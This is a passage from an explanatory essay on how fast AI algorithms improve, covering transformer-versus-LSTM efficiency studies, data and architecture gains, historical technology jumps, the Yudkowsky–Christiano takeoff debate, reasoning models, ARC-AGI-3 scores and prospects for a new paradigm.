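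The gains were also smaller in combination. When the researchers reverted four components of the transformer at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 they expected from the separate results. They suggest that replacing parts one at a time exaggerates how much each part matters, just as a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain at this small scale. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into fragments, and "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each fragment, brought the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

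### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains at larger scales. The LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is one of the older designs that keep a running summary of the text. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to about 20 and 29 million adjustable values, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

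C is compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain for any model because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant for each design, and α describes how quickly loss falls as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer with its early components restored had an α of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed α.

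The LSTM improves more slowly than the transformer as compute increases, so the gap between them widens. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a removable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At 2017 compute levels, the researchers estimated that it needed about 77 times as much. The two slopes imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

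They identified one other change whose value grew with scale, and it was unrelated to architecture. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models and less on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, showing that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The mistake wasted little compute at the scales Kaplan's group had tested, but more at larger ones.

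Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute of a notable model in 2023, and reach the following totals. Because gains multiply, the last column gives shares on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, trained by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
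| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All changes whose value stays constant with scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

This leaves a factor of 6.5 between their total and the 22,000 they set out to explain. They suggest better data, better text splitting, many small untested innovations or errors in their slopes could account for the gap.

The slopes are the weakest part of the calculation, because it extends them to 2023 models that used thousands of times more compute than the largest experiments. If the difference between the two slopes is off by 25% either way, and the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But counting operations leaves out the time an LSTM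 loses because it can't process a whole text at once. The new architecture and the Chinchilla correction together accounted for most of the gain in every variation the researchers tried, so that claim is much safer than the figure of 352.

### Savings that grow with compute

Suppose that a new design divides the compute needed by C to the power of 0.1, where C is the amount of compute used. The saving is tenfold at C = 10¹⁰ and a hundredfold at C = 10²⁰. If developers multiply their compute by 4.1 each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, the saving grows by about 15% a year even if nobody invents anything else. Someone who compared each year's best model with the old design would report steady progress in algorithms, but would report none if they compared it with the first model of the new design.

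The same thing happens with real figures. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that measure is zero.

These results partly support both sides of the argument about sudden progress. One architecture, the transformer, accounts for most of the measured gain, so a single design can be worth more than a decade of refinements. But the improvement from the transformer was smaller when it appeared in 2017, and grew to 352-fold over six years as companies bought more chips.

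The gain from the transformer rose gradually because developers found it early, when they had less compute. If they had kept using LSTMs until 2023 and only then found the transformer, they would have gained a factor of several hundred all at once. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a method worth a factor of 3 today might be worth 100 if people first found it years later, with much more compute. By late 2026 the largest companies had more compute than ever, so a new design whose advantage grows with compute could produce a bigger jump than the transformer did.

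But a method whose savings grow with scale is also harder to miss. Forethought observes that even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at 2026 scale. A better design is unlikely to stay hidden for long if anyone tries it on a large cluster, so a late, enormous jump is less likely. The undiscovered method Byrnes predicts could be an exception, since he expects it to do nothing impressive until its inventors have worked out almost all of it. Before then, a company would have little reason to spend millions testing it at scale.

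Small tests can mislead in either direction. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a method could perform worse in small experiments but better in large ones. A group with ten chips could never discover such a method's value. Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team surprises the world, therefore requires a method that already shows its advantage with little compute. He expects such a method, but the transformer's history provides no precedent for one.

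### Many small steps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 essay that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to use compute more efficiently. He wrote that many of these improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2 and a few by 10, and guessed that together they improve it by a factor of about 4 a year.

An online competition provides an unusually complete history of this kind of work, because everyone who sets a record has to publish their code. Since 2024, contestants have raced to train a small model, about the size of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset, using eight H100 chips. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) estimates that the methods in use improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026, or around thirtyfold in total. Changes to details of the architecture contributed the most.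 In the competition for a somewhat larger model, most records beat the previous one by a modest amount, and the gains were about the same at both sizes.

The competition also suggests that the earlier study missed some innovations. For 2019 to 2023, the innovations in that study imply a gain of 2.85, while the competition's average rate implies 6.77. Gundlach thinks some of the difference comes from tricks that work only for this one small model, but that he and his colleagues probably did overlook some innovations. A commenter on Byrnes's analysis listed about 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that the study didn't test. Gundlach replied that the study stops in mid-2023 and that he considers many of the later techniques important.

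The gains from some changes that look like small steps may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the advantage of mixture of experts as a constant factor of about 2. Forethought cites two other studies that put it at 7 and 20 at much higher levels of compute, and both found it still growing. These estimates differ too much to settle how large the gain is, but if either study is right, the transformer wasn't the last change whose advantage grows with scale.

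### Byrnes's accounting

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have increased efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He multiplies a factor of about 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the other refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for those they didn't. He categorizes separately techniques that let a model handle long texts, engineering that makes better use of particular chips, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that enable new abilities and are hard to express as efficiency gains.

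He thinks Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed, but at only 40% when it builds a larger cluster, because the chips have to wait for one another. If its engineers get the figure back to 60%, that is a real 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider sees only more chips running at the same efficiency as before. Adding the 1.5 to the growth in hardware would count the improvement twice. This account fits the published figures that one commenter collected for large training runs from 2019 to 2025, in which companies used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity, with no strong upward trend.

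As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests and costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost around $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes shows how this 600-fold saving could break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He chose the last three numbers to fit his account, so this breakdown shows that the account is possible, but many other combinations would also multiply to 600.

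Byrnes wrote the analysis because of an old dispute about takeoff. If researchers soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow, a new paradigm would need little refinement after the key idea. If efficiency comes from thousands of person-years of small discoveries, the first version would be inefficient and improve slowly, as Greenblatt expects. Byrnes thinks the history of LLMs supports the quick scenario, but he admits that he isn't an expert on training them and that one technology's history is weak evidence about another's.

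The history only partly fits Byrnes's view. A factor of 10 is small compared with the transformer's contribution, but it still took eight years and a very large research effort. Correcting Kaplan's rule took two years even though the fix was simple, partly because finding the error required a series of expensive training runs. Byrnes answers that a brain-like method would need so little compute that researchers could run such tests quickly. His case for a fast takeoff therefore relies more on his guess about compute than on the history of LLMs.

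### How much came from data

Better training data can improve a model without changing its design. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from data, although he saw signs that architectures and optimisers had begun to contribute more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining seven published model recipes (architecture, optimiser and training settings), one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public collections of text from the same years. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The newest data was 12.0 times as efficient as the oldest, and the newest recipe 3.7 times. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Here too, the combined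 gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is 44.

They started from GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their result doesn't rule out a large gain from the earlier switch from LSTMs to transformers. The ranking might also change at larger scales. Small models can't store much and benefit greatly from carefully selected text, while large models may do better with more text of lower quality. Patel and Han add that much of the work on model design made it possible to train large models at all, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Measuring savings at small scale misses most of that value.

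### Designs after the transformer

Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work a transformer does to compare word fragments with one another. Several newer designs, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, go back to keeping a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work. Developers can train these designs largely in parallel, which avoids the main practical fault of the old LSTM.

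These designs have roughly matched transformers in quality. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares 292 training runs of a standard transformer with 380 of xLSTM, an updated LSTM, and reports competitive performance. Hybrids that mix the two kinds of layer have done somewhat better. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that they often equal or beat pure transformers, even though few of their layers compare fragments directly. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) finds that hybrids predict text better on average, but that transformers match them, and sometimes do better, when the next fragment repeats something earlier in the text or closes an open bracket.

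*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) has the most direct evidence on whether such gains grow with compute. It compares transformers, purely recurrent models and hybrids trained on identical data, with 60 to 760 million parameters. The hybrids needed less data and compute, but the three designs improved with scale at statistically indistinguishable rates. A hybrid's saving should therefore stay about the same as compute increases, unlike the transformer's saving over the LSTM.

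In these comparisons, nine years of work on alternatives have produced useful savings but no second change of slope. This is some evidence against expecting another large gain from rearranging the layers of a language model. It is much weaker evidence about what a different paradigm could do, because the new designs all learn the same task from the same kind of text. The experiments also use far smaller models than the leading ones, and detecting a difference in slope can require a large range of compute.

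Gundlach and colleagues found the 352-fold gain by deliberately comparing the transformer with a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012. If an improved LSTM such as xLSTM can compete with transformers, then comparing every fragment directly with every other isn't the only way to get most of the benefit. Without Google's 2017 paper, other researchers might have reached similar efficiency another way. They would probably have taken longer, though, because xLSTM's designers could draw on years of experience with transformers.

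### Why estimates of the yearly gain differ so much

Estimates of how fast AI training becomes more efficient range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year. The highest are in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superhuman AI. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI and reached a figure in between.

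| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Public recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Fixed model size and data, 2019–2026 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Experiments extrapolated to larger compute, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho's later guess | 10 | All training, including reinforcement learning |
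| Scher, median | 16 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |
| Scher, weighted average | about 60 | The same data |

Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. The low figures mostly describe text prediction, the first stage of training. Scher counts everything that helps a newer model match an older one on a set of ten tests, including reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Scher's method doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model, which is reasonable for estimating how soon others can catch up but would be misleading for estimating how fast the best models improve. Recent models also raise their scores by doing more calculation when they answer, which the training total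 doesn't include.

The data are also thin. For each level of test performance, Scher finds the models that reached it with the least compute so far and fits a line to them. Some lines are fitted to only two or three models. One line implies a yearly gain of about 2 and another a gain of 30,000, so the overall estimate depends heavily on how he combines them. The median is 16, while a weighted average on a logarithmic scale gives 57. A critic pointed out that this range makes the method look unreliable, and that newer models may be better prepared for the particular tests. But the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a gain of 12.7, not far from Scher's 20.

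Ho's 2024 figure also has problems. Its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64, and it assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this assumption could lower the estimated rate by up to a factor of nine. Ho now gives 10 as his best guess, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and says his answer might change from one day to the next.

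How long a small group would stay behind a large one depends on which of these figures is right. Suppose that the first superhuman system took a hundred times as much compute as a small company could afford. At a threefold gain each year, the company would need a little over four years to catch up. At sixteenfold it would need about 20 months, and at sixtyfold less than 14. The faster rates apply only if followers can learn from the leader's methods or outputs, so a leader that kept its system private could stay ahead considerably longer.

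## How often progress jumps, and when a new approach might arrive

The transformer is only one invention, so it can't show how often a discovery puts a technology far ahead of its past trend. To find out, the research group AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020).

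### Ten large jumps

The researchers measured a jump by how many years early the progress came. In their example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years. They called it robust if, in their judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

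They found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events account for all 14.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
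| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
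| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. But many of the trends go back centuries, and on average each had about one such jump per thousand years. Even that rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that they or others suspected had jumped, and offered bounties for suggestions. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound. On the other hand, the researchers examined some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

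For AI, the ten-year minimum is a bigger problem than the choice of trends. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a ten-year jump would be a ten-billionfold improvement. The study included two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and found no ten-year jump in either. Grace (2020) adds in *Discontinuous progress in history* that AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of the earlier trend, though that trend was very short. A jump of a few years would be a huge event in AI today. The study provides almost no evidence about how common jumps of at least two years are, which is what Greenblatt estimates.

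### Jumps that depend on the measure

Some of the ten jumps came from steady progress that the record didn't measure. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes got faster for another 16 years, but they couldn't set an Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. The missile is an even clearer case. It has no power for most of its flight, so it must start extremely fast to cross an ocean, and the first one to do so had to beat every aeroplane by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

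A jump by one measure may also be no progress by another. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy for their weight than ordinary explosives, but as far as the researchers could tell, they weren't clearly cheaper for the same effect. The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the expected trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early on a curve that was already bending upwards, and that curve fits the warships of the period better.

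The jump in superconductors most resembles the kind of discovery Byrnes expects in AI. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists had been raising the record for that temperature since 1911, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1986 two researchers tried a ceramic instead of the usual metal alloys and found one that worked at about that limit. A year later a related ceramic worked above 90 kelvin. The new class of material broke the earlier trend and sped up later progress, with the record rising by 5.7 degrees a year after the discovery, compared with 0.41 before it. Grace found that jumps and changes in the rate of progress often came together. The rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change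 coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

### Why large jumps are rare

Christiano's 2018 explanation is that a crude version of an invention is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first. If the good version would be very valuable, the crude one is probably worth something too. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky quotes an example from the 2018 essay. Someone who can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform the world and earn enormous profits. People therefore invest early, and many people make the easy improvements before anything dramatic happens. Christiano says that large improvements are easier to find where nobody has spent much, and he expected spending on AI to rise until the supply of skilled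 people limited it.

Some of AI Impacts' evidence fits this. Its researchers separated features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, from other measures. Counting less certain jumps, the features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend and the other measures averaged 0.7. Shipowners want to make money, and a bigger ship only sometimes helps, so a single enthusiast could build the *Great Eastern*, which was five times as heavy as any ship before it. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons are the most famous exception to Christiano's rule, but here too the effort jumped. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, less than a year before the war began, and the United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars building a bomb.

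Yudkowsky replied that having most of the parts of an invention doesn't give you most of its results. If an AI needs 20 insights, a version with 19 of them won't necessarily be 95% as intelligent or have 95% of the effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

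His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 new neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, and if each releases 1.001, it grows. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, while the second has grown about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a threshold like this. Christiano answered that a mediocre version of such AI would come first here too. He expected AI to be speeding up research noticeably while each doubling in speed still took about a year, and he expected later doublings to take less time.

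Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest about chimpanzees and humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to science and spaceships. Christiano thinks this is weak evidence about AI. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential, whereas AI companies select for usefulness and would already have made such a change. Yudkowsky replied that what people select for doesn't alter which designs are possible. He argued that a modest number of genes gave humans many new abilities at once, so designs that generalise this widely exist, and AI researchers might find one before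 weaker systems have had much effect. Scott Alexander concluded that the comparison with chimpanzees shouldn't carry much weight, and that there are enough historical analogies to support either side. Christiano is also less certain than the debate suggests, as he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The history of aeroplanes partly supports both of them. Crude aeroplanes existed for 16 years before the Atlantic crossing, as Christiano would expect, but the crossing record still jumped. In the 2021 exchange, he said that whether progress jumps depends mainly on whether people build the first version before or after it would be a really big deal. People built the first LLMs well before that point. He predicted poor coding assistants and then slightly better ones, and they did improve gradually over the next five years. Byrnes expects a method whose early versions do nothing useful.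 Investors would have no reason to spend money on such a method early, so Christiano's argument would be much weaker for it.

### What reasoning models changed

The largest recent change in the trend came with the reasoning models of 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale; METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results.

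For three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line worked best. This may be because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for. But there was also only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

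The first reasoning models kept the transformer. Over the same few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and gave them more computation when they answered. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes, and several other accelerating curves predict almost as well as the two lines. The measures that show faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Still, if Epoch's explanation is right, progress can speed up without a new architecture, so people who wait for one as the sign of faster progress may miss the change.

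With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the combined index since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. By September 2026, the reasoning line had reached 165, while the non-reasoning line would have reached about 145 if it had continued. That gap equals about three years of progress at the non-reasoning rate, so most of the gain came from faster progress after the jump. The superconductors followed a similar pattern. The number of years is approximate, because the non-reasoning line rests on ten models and a point on the index has no natural unit.

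### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on one test rose far more abruptly in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without telling it the rules, and people can solve all of them. When the test launched in March, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best AI score of 0.5%. In September it scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% using its standard harness, the software through which a model sees the game and makes its moves. The pace of progress on Epoch's index barely changed. The index's trend line, fitted before Astra came out, projected a score of 165.3 for the day of release, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8, and Epoch later scored Astra at 167.

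| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch's index | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% |

Claude Opus 5 didn't even set a record on Epoch's index, since Claude Fable 5 had scored slightly higher in June.

A score can rise this quickly because a hard task often requires many correct steps in a row. If a game takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time finishes the game 0.6% of the time. If its success rate on each step rises to 95%, it finishes 60% of the time. The model has become much more reliable at each step, but judging by the score alone, it seems to have suddenly gained a new ability.

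For its mathematics index, Epoch AI uses a formula with the same property:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The parameter a measures how sharply a task separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 0.5, a model ten points below a task's difficulty solves it 0.7% of the time, and a model at the task's difficulty solves it half the time. On the combined index, ten points is less than nine months of progress at the current rate. If most tasks in a test have similar difficulty, the whole score can climb within those months. A broad index includes many tests, some nearly solved and some still almost impossible, so scores on only a few of them are rising quickly at any moment.

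The software around the model, called the harness, also made a large difference. On the day it recorded Astra's score of 62.7%, the ARC Prize Foundation also tested the model with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, and Astra scored 99.9%. The score rose 37 points without any change to the model, so comparisons over time need to use the same harness.

The leap on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that AI as a whole jumped in 2026. But Yudkowsky's objection also applies to the smooth index, since an average can rise steadily even in the year a decisive ability appears. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone cares when it goes from 5 to 15, but the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Continuous progress can also be fast. Another Astral Codex Ten post compares gradual AI progress to the face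 of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly lower than the next but nobody would want to ski down. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which the post discusses, has no sudden jump, but AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs by economic value to all of them in about three years.

### How long until the next paradigm

In May 2026 Alexander tried to estimate when a new paradigm as important as the transformer might arrive. Astral Codex Ten uses a rule known as Lindy's law, by which something that has lasted a certain time should be expected to last about as long again. If the last breakthrough happened a years ago, the chance of waiting more than t years for the next one is:

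P(wait exceeds t) = a ÷ (a + t)

The formula assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between one breakthrough and the next. If the remaining wait is longer than t years, the a years already gone make up less than a ÷ (a + t) of the interval, and the chance of being that early in the interval is also a ÷ (a + t). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of waiting more than nine years is 9 ÷ 18, or one half. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years. The estimate has a long tail, with a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 27 years.

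The answer depends heavily on which breakthrough starts the clock. The table applies the formula to the landmarks that Alexander lists.

| Starting event | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years | 71% |
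| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer neural networks, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years | 14% |

Each row covers advances of a different size. If getting from LLMs to AGI takes an advance as basic as deep learning, the fourth row applies, and a new paradigm has less than a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. If it takes only another change on the scale of reasoning models, the wait could be very short. Most of the disagreement between LLM sceptics and optimists is about which row applies, and the formula can't settle that.

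Alexander's landmarks come 43, 7, 5 and 2 years apart, but this apparent acceleration may be partly because recent events are easier to count as landmarks. Someone drawing up the list in 2050 might leave out the chatbots of 2022 or treat everything since 2017 as one development. The formula also doesn't give precise forecasts. In 1980, 13 years after the 1967 landmark, it would have given a median date of 1993 for the next one, which on Alexander's list came in 2010. It would have given about a 30% chance of a wait at least that long, so the result wasn't very surprising, but such a wide forecast would have been little use to anyone planning in 1980.

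Alexander expects a shorter wait than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI will increasingly help them. But in the same post he says the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If so, most of the additional researchers are refining LLMs, and their number is a poor measure of the effort going into finding a replacement.

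### Who is betting on something else

A few well-known researchers are looking for a new approach. The article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, in the AI publication Transformer, describes several of them. Their main complaint is that today's systems need far too much experience. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

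Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has founded AMI Labs to build what he calls a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will develop and how different actions would change it. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into a more abstract description and predicts that instead of every pixel of a video or every word of a text. This lets it ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun wants to combine it with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a version developed at Meta, moved unfamiliar objects on command. That is useful generalisation, but Transformer notes that planning with such models is still limited to short, specific tasks.

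Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose work on AlexNet helped to start the era of large neural networks, says that the field has returned from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research". He means that making models bigger is no longer enough. This is a judgement about strategy, and he doesn't name a replacement that anyone could test. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, have been more specific about the direction. They argued in 2025 that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, by acting and seeing what happens, and much less from human text. Their proposal changes the source of data and the training method, but could leave the architecture as it is. AlphaZero is still the best demonstration of this approach, though it learned only board games, which limits what it shows about other tasks.

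The company Pathway has changed the architecture itself. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, Pathway's BDH-CQ model reasons in repeated internal loops over arrays of numbers instead of writing out its reasoning as text. More loops take more time but no more memory. With only 150 million adjustable values, the model solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 test of inferring visual rules from a few examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in its lowest reasoning setting, scored slightly higher at about 11 times the cost. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, says he replicated the result.

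BDH-CQ's score of 30% is far below the best LLMs' score of about 98% on the same test, so the result shows that BDH-CQ is cheap but not that it is more capable. The comparison with Luna is also uneven, because Luna is a general language model and Pathway has not yet built one with its design. Pathway plans to scale up to 600 billion adjustable values, 4,000 times the present size. That would test the architecture properly, since many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

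Another group is modeling physics instead of language. Business Standard reports that Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and the engineer Benedikt Jenik have founded Accelerated Understanding, which uses neural operators for this. An ordinary neural network learns to turn one list of numbers into another, while a neural operator learns to turn one continuous quantity into another, such as today's air pressure across a region into tomorrow's. The company says that its model took in five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about five million times what leading LLMs can usually handle. It hopes to sell the system for designing chips, predicting extreme weather and controlling robots. A large capacity for physical data is little evidence of general reasoning, so neural operators could become very valuable in science and engineering without leading to AGI.

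Some of these projects are well funded. Project Prometheus, an AI company backed by Jeff Bezos that once tried to recruit Anandkumar and Jenik, raised $12 billion in June 2026 to automate the manufacture of complex physical systems. Such funding supports Christiano's view that the prospect of profit attracts effort early, and makes a promising alternative less likely to go unfunded for long.

### Whether a new paradigm would continue the trend

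Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that forecasters should keep extending the current trend even if LLMs stop improving. He expects AI labs to try the alternatives they already know about, find one that works within a few months of confusion, and continue from where LLMs left off at the same rate of progress.

The first half of this is plausible for any method that improves in public view. A method that starts out worse than LLMs and improves gradually will be about as good as them when it overtakes them, so the record won't jump. No alternative has yet shown general abilities close to those of the leading LLMs, and if one succeeds, it will probably be merely promising for a long time first.

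The claim about the rate is weaker, because Alexander gives no reason why progress should continue at the same rate after a challenger overtakes LLMs. If LLMs are still improving at that point, the challenger must be improving faster to have caught up, so progress should accelerate. It accelerated in this way with reasoning models in 2024, when the yearly gain on Epoch's index more than doubled. If LLMs have already stalled, even a slowly improving challenger could overtake them, and progress might then be slower than before.

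The record could also jump. A new kind of AI might be useless until its last missing part was in place, just as an aeroplane that could fly only halfway across the Atlantic was no use for breaking the crossing record. A method first tried at full scale late in its development could also start well above LLMs, if its advantage grows with compute as the transformer's did. In both cases, the size of the jump would depend on how much the inventors had worked out, and how much computing power they could get, before the method first outperformed an LLM.

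## From a new discovery to a superhuman system

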